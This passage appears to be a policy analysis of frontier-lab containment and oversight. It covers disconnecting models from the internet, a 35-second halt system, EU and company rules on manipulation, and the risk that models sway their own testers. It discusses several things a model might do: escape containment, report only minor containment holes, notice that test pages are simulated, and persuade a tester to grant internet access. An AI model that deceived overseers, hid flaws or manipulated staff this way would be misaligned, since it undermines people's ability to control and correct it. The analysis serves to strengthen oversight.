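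OpenAI had also cut models off from the internet. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes that followed:

- Frontier training now runs without live internet access.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment.
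- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- OpenAI reviews each model before staff may use it and again before its release.

Disconnecting a model from the internet protects better than instructing it not to touch real websites, because it works even when the model does not follow the instruction. It also keeps out prompt injections from live web pages. However, testers of a web-research agent then have to use saved or simulated pages, and the model may detect that these pages never change.

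Continuous testing by capable models should find holes in the containment that people miss. But a model trying to escape might not report the most useful hole it finds, so people should also check the containment with independent tools.

The 35-second limit would sharply reduce the damage from an agent that had started deleting files one after another. An agent that took one action per second could take at most 35 more after the order to stop. The limit can't undo an email or a payment, and it doesn't cover the time before someone gives the order. In the Philadelphia case, which involved a different company, the delay before anyone noticed and reported the problem was about 150,000 times as long as the 35-second limit. Faster detection would therefore probably prevent more harm than a faster stop.

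### What the EU and company frameworks require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for powerful models. Its signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. A signatory could claim to meet the commitment by offering either a six-week pilot with a handful of models or an open-ended placement with staff-level tools.

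The code also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. This risk covers models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A tester who can approve an unreleased model's internet access arguably makes such decisions, but the code was written to address harm to society, and a company could comply without checking whether a model had influenced its own staff.

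In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm on a large scale. The framework classes this as misuse, meaning that a person uses the model to manipulate others. Persuading one tester to grant an unwise permission would fall far short of the threshold, although that permission might matter more than thousands of changed opinions.

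OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would rely instead on its terms of use and on monitoring after release. Neither can protect a tester who works with a model before its release. OpenAI still has internal alignment tests that look for deception and manipulation, and Transluce will examine these among others. Such tests are useful for measuring how a model behaves, but they don't show whether the people running them have become too trusting.

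### Influence on testers, voice and brain implants

Neither RUSI's controls nor Transluce's published terms include anything for a tester who suspects that a model is changing her judgement. The closest protection in the SL5 draft is joint approval of sensitive operations by two people. The draft justifies this by the risk from a single compromised person and the limits of private vetting. Joint approval would also help if a model had persuaded one of the two people, provided that the other had not heard the same arguments.

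Embedded evaluators could report on this problem if their agreements covered it. The transcripts that Transluce will review come from training and evaluation runs, so evaluators would also need records of employees' conversations with models. They could then look for cases where an employee granted an exception soon after a model argued for it. Employees might see this as surveillance, so the evaluators would need to report patterns without naming anyone.

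The rules on voice mainly address leaks and hidden instructions. Under the SL5 draft, soundproofing keeps people outside a Red Zone from overhearing conversations, and software must screen outside audio for attacks before a model receives it. This screening would catch some commands hidden in recordings, but it wouldn't stop a synthetic voice from using its tone to influence the operator inside the room. Neither RUSI's controls nor Transluce's terms contain a rule about speaking to a model.

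None of these three documents has a rule written for brain-computer interfaces either, understandably, since nobody is publicly known to test an unreleased frontier model through one. The SL5 draft would still affect them by accident, because its ban on wireless devices in Red Zones has no exception for medical implants. An operator whose implant transmits by radio could not work there, even if she used it only to move a cursor. US agencies already review hearing aids and similar devices individually before allowing them into secure rooms, and a laboratory could do the same for an implant.
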